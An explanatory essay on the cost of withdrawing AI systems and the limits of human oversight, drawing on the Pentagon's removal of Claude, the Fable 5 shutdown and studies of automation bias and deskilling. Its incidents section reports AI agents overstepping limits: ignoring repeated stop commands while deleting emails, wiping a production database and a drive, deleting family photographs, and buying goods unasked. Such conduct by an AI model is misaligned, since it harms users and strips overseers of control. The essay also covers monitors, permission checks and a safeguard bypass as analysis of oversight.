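The director may also give the queue more weight than the errors, because a queue of 18,400 claims makes the evening news within a week, while a wrongly refused claimant may never appeal. If the director counts the full cost of the queue but only the $100 of each error that falls on the agency, the 10-day threshold rises to about 3,000 errors a day, or 15% of all claims.

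Switching off only part of the system can be much less disruptive. If the fault affects only claims with a tenancy agreement, and 1,000 of those arrive each day, the 100 caseworkers can decide them all by hand while the AI handles the rest. But the agency has to know which claims are affected. That is easy when the fault concerns one type of document, but much harder when the fault is in how the AI assesses recovery, because that could affect any disability claim.

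### What makes up the withdrawal cost

The calculation so far includes only lost output. A dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows several other drawbacks of switching an AI system off. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI at once but gave the Pentagon six months, because the technology was already embedded in military platforms, as PBS reported.

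Three weeks later, Reuters reported in Air Force Times (2026) that removal meant some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. This lowers output, and the loss would be far greater at an organisation that had dismissed the people who used to do the work.

Other software also depended on Claude. Palantir's Maven platform, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps with targeting, contained workflows built with Claude's coding tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform. When systems are linked, the order in which they are shut down can matter too. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop by pressing a button, with a process plant, which has to be shut down in sequence. If the benefits agency's decisions feed a payments system and a fraud detector, someone has to work out what each will do when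 the decisions stop arriving.

Contracts and approvals add delay and expense. A government contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement for use on military networks could take 12 to 18 months. The benefits agency might owe its vendor a minimum fee for years after switching the system off.

Users may also become attached to an AI system, and the people who have to carry out an order to withdraw it may prefer to keep it. One contractor said that the Pentagon's IT staff hated the order because they had only just got operators comfortable with AI. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same in the hope that the two sides would settle.

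Finally, an organization that switches off its AI system may fall behind rivals that keep theirs running. This matters a great deal to an army or a software company, but hardly at all to a benefits agency, which has no competitors. An army or company would lose less from a shutdown if its rivals stopped at the same time.

### Costly, impossible, or only a change of supplier

A shutdown that is impossible tomorrow may be possible over two years, though expensive. The agency cannot find 1,150 more trained caseworkers by Monday at any price. With enough notice, it could train them and then pay them about $46 million a year, or $160 each per working day. It would lose that option if nobody were left who could teach the work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep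 their decision rights, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The high cost of switching a system off is therefore weak evidence that people have lost control permanently, though it is direct evidence that they have less effective authority now.

A shutdown can also do harm when no human wants it. Conitzer imagines a powerful AI whose main goal is to be switched off and which does useful work only because it has not yet found a way to achieve that. People come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then it finds a way. A vendor's bankruptcy or a long power cut could do similar damage even if the AI had no such goal.

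An agency that replaces one supplier's AI claims system with another's can get rid of a fault that only the first system had, but it still has no caseworkers. To give up AI altogether, it would have to reorganize the work so that people could do it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the model takes much longer.

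### The Pentagon's seven months

The Pentagon was changing supplier, and a memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Units could apply to keep Claude for longer for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists" (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). This exemption comes close to writing the withdrawal rule into policy, because it let units keep the system where removing it would be too disruptive.

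Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only AI model cleared for classified use (Fortune, 2026). By 1 May the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, seven months after the memo, according to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) notes that nobody had explained why stopping took a month longer than planned.

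Seven months is a long time to keep using a product described in the memo as an unacceptable risk, and Reuters' sources said that the military kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the blacklisting. By the withdrawal rule, the Pentagon behaved as though removing Claude quickly would have been worse than the risk of keeping it. But its leaders may never have thought the risk was very large. In August a federal judge ruled that the government had gone beyond the contract dispute to punish Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting a month later, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If the label was mostly meant to pressure the company, the delay shows little about how much danger the Pentagon would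 accept.

At seven months, the move was also faster than the contractor's estimate of 12 to 18 months. People who like a system, or who sell services around it, have reason to overstate how hard it is to remove. But the Pentagon may have hurried its approvals, so a careful move might have taken longer.

The withdrawal did not last for civilian agencies. In September they could still get Claude for $1 per user under an offer that Anthropic had just extended (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

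### A model withdrawn in one evening

Anthropic withdrew two new models far more quickly in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. The government then learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on 12 June officials tried for hours, without success, to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model.

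At 5:21 that afternoon the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, had a script that sent Fable a message about once a minute. The script received its last reply just before 9:58 pm, about four and a half hours after the order arrived, and got an error a minute later.

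Switching Fable off caused little disruption compared with the benefits agency's case. Fable had been public for three days, so few organisations could have dismissed staff or rebuilt their software because of it. Anthropic's other models kept running, and Willison's script received an error message with a recommendation to use one of them. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which suggests that the disruption from a shutdown depends less on the number of users than on how far they have reorganised their work around the system.

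The episode is weaker evidence of what an operator will choose to do. Anthropic thought the bypass posed little danger and turned down the government's request, as the withdrawal rule would predict for a company that saw little harm in leaving the model on. The order then made it illegal to leave the model on. The officials who decided on the shutdown also bore few of its commercial costs, so the decision was easier for them than it would be for the director.

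Bringing the models back took 19 days. The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, though access through other companies' cloud platforms was to follow. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Perez calls this a structured reopening, in which access returned in stages that depended on evidence, and finds that existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this step.

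### When users want a model back

Within weeks, Anthropic found it hard to restrict Fable on its own initiative. It was short of computing capacity, so it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions on 8 July and charge for it by use. After complaints, it postponed the change to 12 July, Android Authority reported in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). It then announced that Fable would stay in its more expensive plans from 20 July. In a later post, Willison (2026) attributed the reversal to competition, chiefly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

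OpenAI had faced a similar problem a year earlier, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, some because they had come to see the old model as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. GPT-5 could have supplied any output these users lost, so the obstacles to withdrawing GPT-4o were almost entirely the users' attachment to it and the business OpenAI might lose as a result.

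OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The figure is low partly because only subscribers could choose the model, but it suggests that attachment can fade if users have time to move. The two reversals show that users can make it hard for a company to withdraw a model. Neither company was trying to remove a dangerous model, however, so it is unclear whether either would have reversed a withdrawal prompted by a serious safety problem.

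### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The closest thing to a test of taking AI away from a whole country dates back to 2023. At the end of March that year, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop handling Italians' data through ChatGPT, and the company blocked access from Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

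The same study found a sharp rise in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks, so the quick recovery may have happened partly because some programmers got ChatGPT back, rather than because people can easily do without AI. The size of the drop is also doubtful. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same researchers, found no uniform fall among more than 36,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

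ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, and the programmers had spent almost all their careers without it. It answered questions in a chat window, whereas current AI agents write and change whole programs. The Italian result is therefore a poor guide to how much a ban would disrupt work now, particularly at a company whose staff have never worked without AI.

### Models that no supplier can switch off

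Anthropic could withdraw Fable because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file of numbers that makes the model work, and anyone can download the file, adapt it and run it on their own machines. Neither the developer nor a government could then turn off every copy by sending a message.

In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies that use Chinese models of this kind. The companies they contacted include Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). By July they had talked with Airbnb and Anysphere about the technical, commercial and security questions that using the models raises.

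If Congress barred such models, each company using one would have to replace it and lose any work put into adapting it. The Pentagon changed its main supplier in seven months, on classified networks with strict approval rules. A single company could probably replace a Chinese model faster than that if a good substitute existed. Removing the models from the whole economy would take longer, since someone would have to find every copy, including those inside products bought from other companies.

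The companies using open-weight models may see no reason to stop. These models reduce the risk that a supplier will raise its prices or cut them off. A government that wanted the models gone would have to impose the cost of removing them on thousands of firms that had so far only saved money by using them.

### Whether competition makes withdrawal cheaper

AI systems should become easier to leave as more companies offer similar models at lower prices, because a customer who dislikes one can buy another. The Pentagon's experience supports this. It had one approved model at the start of the year and several by the autumn. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending his own department's decision, but the department did make the switch. Free models should make leaving easier still. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew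 Lohn Testimony*, told a US government commission on relations with China that Chinese open models are good enough for many uses and now undercut American services.

Competition lowers the cost of changing supplier, which can restore some effective authority. If the benefits agency kept a second company's system ready, it could stop using the first one the day a reviewer found the tenancy error. Switching would help much less if the second system misread tenancy agreements in the same way, which is a real possibility because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

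For the supplier, competition can make withdrawing a model more expensive. Anthropic had to keep Fable in its subscriptions because customers could go to OpenAI. A company that withdrew its best model over a safety concern while its rivals kept theirs would risk losing customers, especially if they could switch easily.

Having a choice of suppliers also doesn't make it much cheaper to give up AI. A caseworker who costs $160 a day and decides 16 claims costs $10 a claim. If the price of an AI decision falls from $1 to 10 cents, the extra cost of going back to people rises only from $9 to $9.90 a claim. The volume of work matters more. At 10 cents a decision, the agency might reassess every award each month instead of once a year, and go from 20,000 decisions a day to 60,000. It would then need 3,750 caseworkers to replace the AI, even if ten companies were competing to supply the system. The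 agency could give up the extra reassessments in an emergency, unless the law required them by then.

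## When human oversight covers only part of what AI does

The director of the benefits agency can weigh a shutdown only against faults that somebody has found. The 50 reviewers could reread 5% of the AI system's decisions if they did nothing else, but they also answer appeals and train new colleagues, so suppose they reread 400 a day, or 2%. Of the system's 100 errors a day, two on average land on a reviewer's desk, and reviewers spot 60% of the errors they see. They therefore catch

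100 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2

errors a day, and nearly 99 get through.

### Four gaps

The agency has a volume gap, because its system produces more work than people can examine. Hiring more reviewers would narrow this gap but do little about the three other gaps that oversight can have.

A speed gap occurs when an action takes effect before a person can assess it and step in. If the system sends each payment as soon as it decides a claim, a reviewer who rereads the decision that afternoon is too late to stop the payment. The same can happen with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. When an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

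A visibility gap arises when reviewers can't see what they need to catch an error. Suppose the agency's review screen shows the facts that the AI took from a tenancy agreement, but not the agreement itself. If the AI misread the agreement, even a hundred careful reviewers would approve the resulting award. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary can reverse the meaning of its source by leaving things out, even if every statement in it comes from that source.

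Oversight also has a scope gap if nobody has the job of watching some of a system's effects. The reviewers check whether each award is right, but nobody at the agency checks whether landlords in one town have stopped letting to people on benefits because payments have become unpredictable.

### What a sample can show

Rereading 2% of decisions prevents few errors, but if reviewers pick the claims at random, the agency can still estimate the error rate in the other 98%. In a month of 20 working days, reviewers reread 8,000 decisions and find about 24 errors, or 0.3%. Since they spot only 60% of errors, the true rate is about 0.5%. The count could easily have fallen anywhere between 15 and 35 by chance, so the true rate probably lies between 0.3% and 0.7%, which is precise enough for most purposes. If a software update pushed the rate up to 5%, reviewers would start finding about 12 errors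 a day instead of one and would notice almost at once.

Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. Suppose reviewers check n random decisions and find no disaster. If disasters occur at a rate p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. After a month of 8,000 checks with no disaster, the agency can conclude only that fewer than about 1 decision in 2,700 ends in disaster. At 5 million decisions a year, that could still mean almost 1,900 disasters. To show that the rate is below one in a million, reviewers would need 3 million checks without a disaster, which would take 30 years at 400 a day, and the vendor would have replaced the software many times by then.

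Repeated errors fall in between. If a misreading causes 20 wrong decisions a day, reviewers would notice one about every four days. If it takes three such cases for someone to suspect a pattern, two and a half weeks will have passed and the system will have wronged about 250 claimants. Reviewers can do better, but only if they have some idea where to look. If they suspected tenancy agreements and spent half of their 400 checks on the 1,000 claims a day that involve one, they would find the misreading 2.4 times a day, ten times as often as before.

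An AI system can suggest what people should check, but letting it choose everything they check is risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for SNAP, the main food-benefit programme in the United States. When people reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, just 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors, even if the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect. When ordinary review continued as well, 27 did, because ordinary review can also find errors in cases that the AI has not flagged.

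Partial oversight is therefore not in itself a loss of control. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns and still collect most taxes. With a random 2% sample, the agency can keep control of common errors, as long as someone gets the findings in time to act on them. It cannot manage rare disasters this way and has to prevent them by other means, such as holding any refusal that could leave a family homeless until a caseworker approves it.

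### Approval by habit

These calculations assume that reviewers spot 60% of the errors in the work they review. But people tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Professional training does not always prevent this. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who cited certain court cases nor the trial judge who relied on them in an order had noticed that the cases did not exist.

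Human approval can become a formality even without modern AI. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had already flagged claims whose treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors could sign off the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. At 1.2 seconds a claim, a single reviewer at the benefits agency could review all 20,000 claims in under seven hours, and the agency could say that a human reviews every decision.

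Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a test of how often people catch a planted danger. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If the agency's reviewers were no better than the average tester, they would catch one error every four days.

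The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, because they were in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check that was replacing most permission requests. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers had stopped only six of the 116 it let through. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a human who approves by habit adds almost nothing to a good automatic check.

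Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence of how carefully they review, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently read the plans, though they may reject one because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

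The way companies build agents encourages such habits, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). A person using an agent is supposed to approve its steps, judge whether they are safe and foresee their consequences, all while trying to get a job done. This requires following things such as the agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other programs, which arrive faster than anyone can read. People therefore take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. European law expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the law's oversight rules poorly suited to agents meant to run largely without people.

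Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it in further training. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which users will approve even more quickly. The mechanism is plausible, but their position paper does not measure it in a deployed system.

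The same paper suggests planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the overseer catches. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly recommends measuring detection, not merely whether an approval button exists. The benefits agency could plant 100 wrong decisions in its reviewers' files each month, and would soon know whether the 60% detection rate was accurate. Without that rate, it can't use the number of errors its reviewers find to estimate how many its system makes.

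### How experienced users supervise agents

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan.

Claude Code's users seem to adapt as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each step,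 which leaves them little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

That is a sensible way to supervise an agent, but the data don't measure how well it works. Nobody planted errors in these sessions, so the number that users missed is unknown. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An agent that runs without approvals may also work for longer at a stretch, which gives the user more time to interrupt. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been unusually attentive from the start.

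Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving each step is less practical when a task has many steps, but mistakes are probably also hardest to see on those tasks. All these figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, so users now probably approve fewer actions one by one.

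### Bounding, stopping and undoing

A user who plans to step in when something goes wrong needs a way to do it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what people could do when real agents failed. They picked 950 candidates from 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and checked each against the original reports. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026, which they sorted into 12 kinds of failure. The user took part at each step in 453 of these incidents, and the agent took the lead in the other 242.

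All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups, but autonomy changed the form they took, because a user can reject a chatbot's wrong answer, while an agent's wrong action may already have altered files, accounts or other people's affairs. How much users could limit the damage depended heavily on the agent's setup. Wang and colleagues consider whether a user can set limits before the agent acts, stop it while it is acting, and undo the result afterwards.

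A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had only been able to report what it found, it would have returned a list. Users often type such limits into their instructions, but a technical restriction is more dependable. Wang and colleagues note that an agent weighs a typed limit against its other instructions and can still cross it.

Attempts to stop an agent can also fail. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, without effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Whether users can undo an action depends on what it left intact. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts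 to recover the files largely failed. In general, the researchers found that users could hand over authority or withdraw the whole capability, but had few controls in between.

The incidents also include clear examples of the gaps at the benefits agency. One programming agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for any reviewer to intervene. A user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Another agent, while trying out a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. The stranger had no connection to the agent or its user, and so had no way to oversee it.

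Some of these failures fall outside non-adversarial loss of control, because the agent broke an explicit rule. The lost photographs are a better example, since the agent misread an ordinary request. Wang and colleagues also warn that their counts do not show how common each failure is, because the databases rely heavily on news reports. News reports rarely cover failures that nobody noticed, and those matter most for judging oversight.

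### A trial in which less checking worked

In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists found more cancers with AI support and less human checking. Two radiologists in Sweden normally read every screening mammogram, and half the women had their scans read this way. For the other half, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

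Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, showed that reading work was 44% lower with AI and that screening found 29% more cancers. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

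The trial had no volume gap like the benefits agency's, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. A 44% cut in readings implies that about one scan in eight got a second reader. Before anyone acted on a result, the radiologists looked at both the scan and the AI's assessment of it, so they could use the original evidence to disagree with the AI.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the software version used in the trial gave its top score, which sends a scan to a second reader, to 87% of the cancers that screening detected. But it gave that score to only 45% of interval cancers, and a newer version did no better on those. Most interval cancers, which are the hardest to see at screening, would therefore still go to a single reader.

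Screening programmes can also find out what they missed. Women in Sweden return every 18 months to two years, or sooner if they are at higher risk, and cancers that appear between screenings are recorded in the statistics. The researchers could use these cases to compare the two methods on randomly assigned groups. A hospital that installs a similar system still has to check it locally. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites had to reset the threshold at which it flags a scan.

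The trial had no group in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help. It shows that AI support with fewer readings can outperform two readers without AI, but not that a second reading no longer helps.

The benefits agency could copy the risk scores fairly easily, but it would have to rehire 950 caseworkers to have a person read every claim. When a wrongly refused claimant does not appeal, the agency also has no later sign of the error to count, as cancer screening programmes do with interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings).

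## When overseers lose the skill to judge

The benefits agency's reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the decisions they reread because they spent years deciding claims themselves. They no longer decide claims, so some of that skill may fade. If their detection rate fell to 30%, a month of random checks would turn up about 12 errors instead of 24. The director, still assuming a rate of 60%, would conclude that the AI system was making half as many errors as before.

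The argument behind this example has three premises:

1. Overseeing a task takes much of the skill of doing it.
2. People need practice to gain that skill and to keep it.
3. Automation takes the practice away.

If all three hold, oversight weakens as reliance on automation grows. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators capable, yet people still expect them to handle abnormal situations. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become less able to notice what a contract is missing.

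Experts can lose a skill, which researchers call deskilling. Beginners may never gain it, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes as a more awkward problem because companies are already hiring fewer beginners. People who have the skill may also stop using it to form their own views. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, deskilling is easy to notice because earlier assessments show what a person could once do, and in principle it is easy to repair by restoring practice. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier results to compare.

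### Experts who work with AI every day

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, averaging almost 28 years in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of research on clinical reasoning, found no other direct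 evidence of deskilling.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, the patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could matter a great deal. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues replied to critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

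Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice seems an unlikely reason. In the second period the doctors did 734 colonoscopies with AI and 648 without, so almost half of their work was still unaided. Three months of half-time practice seems too short a time to lose a fifth of a skill built up over decades. A change of habit seems more likely. In an eye-tracking study that Budzyń's team cites, viewers' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was marking it. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmful only if nobody keeps the abilities needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

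A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. That final share was not significantly different from the starting one after adjustment for differences between patients.

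Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when they worked without it, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegians did not rely on AI much, since it never improved their results. The trial had no group that went without AI throughout, and its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a lasting fall of about five percentage points.

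A three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies at a single Japanese centre was also reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept getting better at finding them in colonoscopies done without AI, while weaker ones did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

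These studies don't show what happens when practice stops altogether, as it did at the benefits agency. The doctors still steered the camera and looked at the screen themselves, and they kept doing some colonoscopies without AI. Aviation is a closer match, since an autopilot takes over the flying. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. In simulators, pilots who relied on automation kept their hand control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This evidence is observational too, but it is discouraging for the agency, whose reviewers depend entirely on thinking skills.

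### Why an organisation may let skill fade

An organisation can foresee that its staff will lose skill and still decide not to prevent it. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker and human experts to find errors in its work. As the checker improves, an extra unit of human skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less practice.

In a numerical example, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. It starts rebuilding skill at once, and within ten periods the gap between the two organisations shrinks to 6 percentage points.

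These figures illustrate the model and don't come from a real organisation. The result depends on human skill being a substitute for the checker. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for instance by producing questions that only an expert can answer. An organisation with such a tool would have reason to pay for more practice.

Promising to retrain people after a failure does not solve the problem, because training takes time to work. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, new training takes four periods to have any effect, and 10% of existing skill disappears each period. To have enough skill left when the training starts to help, the organisation must begin with 1.372 times the skill it needs. If the benefits agency needed the skill of 50 good reviewers throughout, it would have to start with the equivalent of 69.

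### Beginners who never learn

The evidence on learning is more firmly causal, because several researchers have randomly assigned who could use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

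The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. It finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. The researchers think the group without AI learned more about debugging because it ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

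In its summary of the trial, Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were beginners only with this library. That makes the result more relevant to overseers, who may also be experienced people facing something new. But the quiz came minutes after the task, so it can't show what participants would have remembered or relearned a month later. The researchers also paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged some to let the AI do the work.

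Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved 11 fraction problems and then three more. Some could use GPT-5 on the first 11, but nobody could use it on the last three. Those who had used AI did worse on the later problems and gave up more readily. The researchers repeated the experiment with a fairer comparison group, who also had a help panel that disappeared before the test. Their panel showed solutions they had already seen.

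*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports something closer to a null result. AI help improved people's play in a game, but when they later played alone, they were not reliably better than people who had never had help. Among those who had AI help, people who did best with it tended to do worse without it. People who had used AI also rated their success in the unaided round more highly than the comparison group rated theirs. An overseer who was overconfident in the same way would be unlikely to ask for training.

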